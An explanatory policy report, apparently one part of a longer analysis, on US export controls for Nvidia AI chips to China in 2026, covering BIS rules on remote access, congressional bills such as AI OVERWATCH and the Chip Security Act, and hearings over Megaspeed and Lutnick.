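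For future sales, the guidance partly addressed the end-user problem by telling exporters to check who owned a customer as well as where it was based. An exporter selling to a "Singaporean" company could no longer ignore its parent in Beijing. But the guidance let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using chips they already had. Bill Huizenga, the Republican congressman who had welcomed the H200 rule in January, challenged Kessler over this at the July hearing. According to Legis1, the guidance seemed to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes.

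That description may be too harsh about smuggling, since the permission covered operators who otherwise followed the regulations, but it is fair about loopholes. BIS had a reason to be lenient if companies had bought chips openly under rules that did not clearly forbid it, but its leniency left some of Nvidia's best chips with owners who would have needed a licence to buy them again. The guidance did not distinguish civilian from military use of the models trained on those chips.

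### The November rule on remote access

The largest change of the year was an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented on it. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster explains that a company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule treats companies from Macau and other places under American arms embargoes the same way.

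"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, the same measure that the H200 rule applies to single chips. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them. If a Japanese company buys 5,000 H200s and plans to rent 2,048 of them to a Chinese laboratory, the rented chips total about 32 million, so an exporter who knows of the plan needs a licence. If the company takes on the laboratory only after delivery, the change of use also requires a licence. BIS counts linked data centres together, so the company can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work across sites that it runs as one system.

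The Chinese laboratory could still rent 750 chips without triggering this control. At the per-chip speed DeepSeek reported for V3, 750 H200s would train that model in about 155 days, compared with 57 on DeepSeek's own cluster. Leading models now need far more computing power than V3 did, and a company that takes several times as long to train one will fall behind. But the laboratory could train a useful model for translation or image analysis, the kind of work Chinese military units have asked for, without exceeding the threshold.

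BIS also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, later mentioned the first three when describing reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence before they face "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of these older arrangements open to challenge.

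The rule's treatment of end users fits Moolenaar's argument better than the KYC conditions do. He had complained that nobody can tell a civilian Chinese company from a military one. The rule instead depends on where the customer has its headquarters, which is much easier to find out and harder to disguise than a private relationship with the army. The drawback is that a Chinese online shop renting enough chips needs the same licence as a weapons laboratory.

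The new control mainly affects data centres outside China. Exports of H200s to China already required a licence, so the control adds little to the safeguards on the sales Moolenaar wrote about. If DeepSeek owned its chips in Hangzhou, it would be in much the same position as before. The control also doesn't cover downloads of published models.

The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's framework and removed BIS's only export classification specific to AI model weights. This had little effect on DeepSeek, because the framework exempted open-weight models and BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The repeal suggests that controlling what Chinese companies do with trained models was not a priority for the officials who wrote the rule.

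Those officials apparently worked outside Commerce. In its announcement, BIS (2026) unusually stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Two days before the announcement's date, CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent blamed Lutnick for failing to ban exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of being a route for Nvidia chips to China. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed the same month.

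This makes it unlikely that Moolenaar's letter to Lutnick led directly to the rule. BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around existing restrictions, which is a different problem from that of an apparently civilian laboratory inside China. Moolenaar and other members of Congress had pressed for action on remote access for some time, and that pressure may well have mattered. But the quarrel over Megaspeed is a much more obvious explanation for the timing than a letter written almost ten months earlier.

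### The position in December 2026

By December Nvidia had conceded part of Moolenaar's argument. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, asked him about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, possibly to customers linked to China's military. Huang replied that "knowing your end users is a real problem", both for Nvidia and for the world, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

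In January, Nvidia responded to the letter by arguing that China's military did not need its chips. Huang's answer to Kim was more candid, but narrower than Moolenaar's claim. Huang was talking about his customers' customers, whom Nvidia never meets, whereas Moolenaar had argued that Nvidia could not foresee military use even by a company its own engineers were helping. Huang also continued to defend selling older generations of chips abroad, provided the government allowed it.

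Huang told senators that Nvidia had introduced Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps verify a chip's identity and location, and had created new posts to oversee compliance and national security. The company had also announced a board committee on these subjects, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). Fleet Intelligence could show that someone had moved a server from Malaysia to Inner Mongolia. However, Huang acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept it. Buyers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse. The technology would not have flagged DeepSeek's use of H800s in its own data centre, which was lawful.

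Lutnick had not yet given senators his own account. He agreed in November to appear at a public hearing on 10 December, then withdrew, and agreed again after Scott threatened to compel him. Stanciuc (2026), in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*, reported that he would instead give a private, sworn and transcribed interview on 17 December. The committee authorised a subpoena in case he did not appear. It had planned to question Kessler alongside him in early December, and it is unclear whether Kessler will now testify separately.

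Senators planned to ask about the department's oversight of Nvidia's exports and the risk of diversion to China. They could also ask for the final KYC terms, any inspection results and the decision on DeepSeek, which would show much more about the safeguards than the public statements do. But the committee did not say whether it would release the transcript.

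## How did other members of Congress respond?

Few members of Congress appear to have responded publicly to the DeepSeek letter. Most members who worked on chip exports had taken a position on H200 sales before Moolenaar wrote. In the following months they focused on smuggling and on giving Congress more control over sales. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the three, relates most closely to the problem Moolenaar described, and he had co-sponsored it almost six weeks before he wrote to Lutnick.

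### Few direct reactions

Moolenaar's colleagues had a chance to raise the letter when a House subcommittee questioned the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement on 24 February. Bill Huizenga, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, discussed DeepSeek in his opening speech but did not mention the letter or Nvidia's engineering help (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). He discussed a Reuters story from the previous night that said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. He called the chips "illegally smuggled", although Reuters' source would not say how DeepSeek had obtained them.

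Smuggling was probably an easier subject for a Republican chairman. Trump had barred Blackwell chips from China, so Huizenga could praise the president and attack DeepSeek in the same speech. Moolenaar's letter was about an American company that had apparently broken no law and a kind of sale that Trump had just approved.

In March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill on chip smuggling. The Select Committee presented the bill as a response to concerns from its April 2025 report on DeepSeek, according to Asianet Newsable.

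### Positions taken before the letter

Some Democrats opposed H200 sales under any conditions. In a 12 January letter to Lutnick, they expressed "alarm and opposition" at Trump's decision (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026). They cited a projection that China could not make a chip as powerful as the H200 until 2028, so selling it would give up a lead of about two years. They also objected to the government's 25 percent share because they said it gives officials a financial reason to approve more chips than is safe.

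One of their five questions was close to Moolenaar's later request. They asked how the department would keep H200s away from organisations connected with the Chinese military and out of military technology research. They asked for an answer by 27 January, the day before Moolenaar wrote.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on 14 January, the day after BIS announced the H200 rule. Gregory Meeks of New York, its senior Democrat, called the policy a strategic mistake and doubted that the administration would "pick the right customers from the start", Nextgov reported. Jim Costa, a Democrat from California, said the ban on military use "rings hollow" because of military-civil fusion. Two weeks later, Moolenaar also cited military-civil fusion as a reason to think that sales would lead to breaches.

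Republicans on the committee were more willing to accept the rule. The chairman, Brian Mast of Florida, warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely. But when Democrats attacked the rule, he pointed to its conditions on military end users and remote access. Huizenga supported the rule on condition that BIS enforced it. In his letter, Moolenaar accepted the rule, as Mast and Huizenga did, but he was almost as doubtful as Costa, a Democrat, that its military condition could work.

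Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the hearing that the condition would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce". In his prepared testimony, FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he called the licence terms "a valiant effort, but not nearly enough" and urged Congress to reverse the policy. Moolenaar had similar doubts about enforcement but asked only that the department try harder to enforce the condition.

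### The case for selling

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the main argument for the sales, which Khawam summarises in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). He argued that if Chinese companies can buy good American chips, they will build their AI systems on them, and Washington will keep some leverage over those systems. Otherwise, they will buy from Huawei and its Chinese competitor Cambricon, which can then spend the money on catching up. According to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), supporters of the sales also said that the H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, so China would remain behind while depending on it.

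Pottinger replied that Beijing would never accept such dependence. He quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who had said days earlier that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". Pottinger also pointed to nearly $70 billion in chip subsidies that Beijing had set aside in December, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. A government that spends this much on its own chip industry is unlikely to abandon that industry because Nvidia sells better chips.

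Later events in 2026 mostly support Pottinger. Beijing held back H200 purchases, so the sales had little chance to create dependence. DeepSeek seems to have remained dependent on Nvidia's chips for training, but it apparently used Blackwells, so its dependence did not result from a policy of selling to China.

### Congressional review of chip sales

The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat advanced AI chips somewhat like weapons. Mast introduced it on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. Moolenaar was one of its six original co-sponsors, all Republicans. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans did not want their AI to contribute to China's "relentless military expansion".

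The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require BIS to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees a copy of the licence application at least 30 days before approving a sale to China or another listed country. BIS would also have to state the number of chips, the end user and every licence condition. Congress could then block the sale by enacting a joint resolution.

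BIS would also have to certify several things about each sale, and these match concerns Moolenaar had raised in separate letters. One certification covers American supply, including the fast memory he wrote about on 14 January. Another is that the sale will not reduce America's lead in total computing power, the basis of his July 2025 proposal.

The certificate on military use matters most for the DeepSeek case. BIS would have to certify that there are "verifiable and enforceable" ways to ensure that the buyer does not and will not "support or enable, directly or indirectly" China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. If the country practises military-civil fusion or has a law that compels help to its security services, BIS would have to explain how the licence conditions address that policy or law.

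If DeepSeek applied for 10,000 H200s, BIS would mainly consider who will hold or use the chips under the H200 rule, but under the bill it would have to consider what DeepSeek itself will enable, even indirectly. Publishing a model that a military command system runs on seems to count, so BIS could probably not sign the certificate unless DeepSeek agreed to stop publishing its models, or at least those it trained on the H200s. A hospital's treatment plans are a less certain case, because officials could argue that they are not a military capability.

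This certificate would therefore have addressed Moolenaar's concern better than the guidance he requested, but it relies on the same department's judgement. Officials who want a sale could read "indirectly" narrowly, and others with no reason to suspect a laboratory could sign in good faith and be wrong, as Moolenaar thought Nvidia had been.

Congress would find it hard to block a sale. Trump could veto a resolution against it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Khawam notes that members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the law that Mast modelled the bill on, and none has stopped a sale.

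The arms-sale procedure has more effect before the formal notice, when the State Department shows planned sales to the committees informally. The department generally does not send the formal notice while a committee's chair or senior minority member objects. If BIS adopted the same practice, four members of Congress could delay chip sales without a vote. Moolenaar would not be one of them, because the Select Committee is not among the committees BIS must notify.

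The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version of the bill on 21 January by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Moolenaar wrote his letter a week later, so the vote was not a response to it. The amended bill kept the review procedure for the H200 but required BIS to refuse licences for more powerful chips, such as the best Blackwells, and for many chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, even if they were no better than an H200. This would stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limits, as it had done with the H800 and H20.

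Both versions would cancel existing licences for these chips and freeze new ones until the administration gave Congress a national strategy. These measures are much harsher than anything in the DeepSeek letter, although Moolenaar was already co-sponsoring the bill when he wrote the letter. He may have intended the letter to get something from the department while the bill waited, or to show that the rule needed a stronger law to support it.

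Sacks opposed the bill. When someone on social media described it as an attack on the president's authority, he replied, "Correct." Khawam considers the constitutional objection weak, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and the president controls exports under laws that Congress passed. Congress has also taken such decisions away from the executive before. In a 1998 defence bill, it moved control of commercial satellites from the Commerce Department to the State Department after concerns about technology reaching China.

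### Checking where chips are

Huizenga's Chip Security Act is meant to detect smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0, according to the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. In June he offered a version as an amendment to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible detection methods and a year to require them for AI data-centre chips sent abroad.

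The department could choose among several methods, including regular inspections and "ping-based" location checks. In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. If the chip were in Inner Mongolia, more than 4,000 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 40 milliseconds. A fast reply therefore rules out a distant location, but a slow one doesn't prove the chip was moved, because the network itself can be slow.

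Under Huizenga's text, the department could not use the bill to require a "kill switch" or hardware changes for location checks. These limits lower Nvidia's costs and make the bill easier for it to accept, but officials who learned of a diversion could not disable the chips. The department could also waive the requirements if they made American chips uncompetitive, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

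Huizenga said that with this bill "DeepSeek can never again use the black market" for chips. That claim is too strong, because smugglers could try to defeat the checks, and chips already in China would not have them. The bill would still make large-scale smuggling harder, but it would not have affected the events in Moolenaar's letter, which did not concern smuggled chips.

A smaller but more relevant part of the amendment would require the Pentagon to report each year on how the Chinese army's Rocket Force uses AI, including how it exploits access to American chip technology. The Rocket Force is only one branch of the Chinese military, but the reports could provide better evidence than the procurement notices Moolenaar relied on.

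### Rented chips and American buyers

The Remote Access Security Act deals with Chinese companies that rent chips instead of buying them. The House passed it on 12 January by 369 votes to 22, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where senators from both parties had already introduced their own version. The Senate did not take up an earlier version that the House passed in 2024.

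The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can license under the 2018 export control act. It covers foreign persons who use a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. BIS would have to write the rules on which chips and customers need a licence, because the bill doesn't specify them. Moolenaar supported the bill, saying it made clear that "cloud compute is subject to U.S. export control law".

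The November 2026 BIS rule on data centres already did part of this by controlling the chips' export and use. The bill would also let BIS regulate their rental, including rentals of chips in the United States.

BIS could also use the new power against a Chinese army unit that rented licensed H200s from a Chinese cloud company. Moolenaar wanted to prevent such rentals, among other things. But the bill would not cover an army hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own server.

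The GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers offer their products to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from that year's final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Khawam. The H200 rule later used a similar idea in its certificates on American supply. The act dealt with who gets chips first, so it would not have helped Nvidia or the government recognise military users. It would probably also have had little effect on a chip like the H800, since Nvidia made it for China and American customers could buy better ones.

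| Bill | Main vote | Position in early December 2026 | Would it cover military use of a downloaded model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | House committee, 42–2 | Agreed for the defence bill, with changes | Possibly, if the original certificate on military use survives |
| Chip Security Act | House committee, 42–0 | Agreed for the defence bill | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Full House, 369–22 | Similar provisions agreed as part of AI OVERWATCH | No |
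| GAIN AI Act | Passed by the Senate in 2025 | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill | No |

None of these bills appears to limit Nvidia's technical support for Chinese AI companies, and none would restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States. House Democrats introduced a competing chip bill, the *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (2025), on the same day that AI OVERWATCH was introduced. Its sponsors included Costa and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who had released the DeepSeek report with Moolenaar in April 2025.

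### Letters to Commerce in the spring

In March, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked Lutnick to pause and review all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips and servers going to China and Southeast Asia. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026), they cited a recent indictment involving the server maker Super Micro Computer. They wrote that BIS could no longer rely on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome".

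Moolenaar had also argued that a seller's assurances were not enough, but his reason was that even an honest seller can be wrong. Banks and Warren were concerned that executives who profit from a sale have a reason to give false assurances. They also proposed a stronger remedy, a pause that would have stopped shipments while BIS checked them.

In May, Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, asked how many H200s had been licensed for China, how many had shipped, and how many more the Commerce Department planned to license (letter published with Office of Sen. Coons, *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports*, 2026). Lutnick had told him at the April hearing that none had gone to China, but Huang had told reporters on 17 March that Nvidia had the approvals it needed from the US and Chinese governments and was restarting production.

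Both men could have been partly right if Beijing approved some purchases in March and then held them back. It is unclear whether Lutnick replied within the week that Coons gave him. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, Coons would not have needed to ask, because BIS would have had to notify Congress of each application.

### The Megaspeed inquiries

Congress put much more pressure on the department in November, after press reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company. In a letter of 11 November, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren and Coons wrote that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, and that the Justice Department was reportedly investigating whether the company had diverted chips to China. That sum is twice what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026.

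The senators were also concerned about how the Commerce Department had handled the case. They wrote, citing press reports, that the department's investigation had moved to the Justice Department and then changed after Nvidia's representatives contacted Commerce officials. They told Lutnick, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records, including those on stock checks at data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. These were allegations, and neither the letter nor the reports it cited establish that Megaspeed sent chips to China or that Nvidia's contacts changed the investigation.

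Moolenaar joined the House inquiry. He, Mast and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, asked Huang to give a transcribed interview on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, to give one the next day. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that Moolenaar said one purpose was to find out about "possible chip diversion", and that the committees would subpoena Huang if he did not agree to a date. Moolenaar had not threatened a subpoena in the DeepSeek letter.

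The Megaspeed case differs from the one in the DeepSeek letter because it involves chips sold to a company outside China that are suspected of ending up in China. Location checks could help detect such transfers, which may be why the Megaspeed reports gave the bills more momentum than the DeepSeek letter had.

*Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said he could not recall key details of the sales to Megaspeed. Senator Andy Kim said Teter had testified in his interview the day before that he had direct access to shape the department's export rules before it issued them, and that he had shared drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance.

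If Kim's account is accurate, companies that the rules were meant to screen had a chance to see them in advance and perhaps influence them. BIS normally has some contact of this kind with companies when it negotiates the conditions of a single licence, but Kim was describing draft rules, which apply to every exporter. Teter's transcript would show which drafts he meant and whether the department knew he was sharing them.

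On 2 December Lutnick agreed to testify publicly on 17 December instead of giving the private interview he had planned. He is likely to face questions about reports that he delayed action against Megaspeed, according to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026).

### The defence bill

The chip bills' best chance of becoming law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga offered his amendment to the House version in June. Banks got AI OVERWATCH included in the Senate version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That month Beijing called the chip measures a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

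*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October. In November, Moolenaar, Mast and Crawford used the Megaspeed reports to call for the immediate passage of four bills as part of the defence authorization. *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) lists them as the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security, Remote Access Security and MATCH Acts, the last of which would restrict China's access to chip-making machines.

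Opponents of chip export restrictions wanted the defence bill to pass without them. In his column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt argued that Congress could protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. Nvidia had won a similar fight over the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. At the December hearing, Banks accused the company of spending $5 million on lobbying against his bill and then claiming to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

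On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Politico, which Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed to join the package, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported the next day. The package has three parts:

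- AI OVERWATCH would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also cover Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or stock checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment, including machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

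The Blackwell ban would mainly prevent Trump from changing his mind, since he already bars those chips from China. It is also shorter than the ban of at least two years that the House committee approved in January, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). Chinese factories need foreign machines to make chips, so the MATCH Act could affect the Chinese military's own supply, which Nvidia described as plentiful. Negotiators softened the act's limits on servicing those machines, so a company such as ASML would need American permission to service them instead of being completely banned from doing so.

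Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December but expected to within days. It was unclear, therefore, whether AI OVERWATCH would still cancel existing H200 licences or require BIS to certify that a buyer would not help China's military, even indirectly. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and Trump had to sign it.
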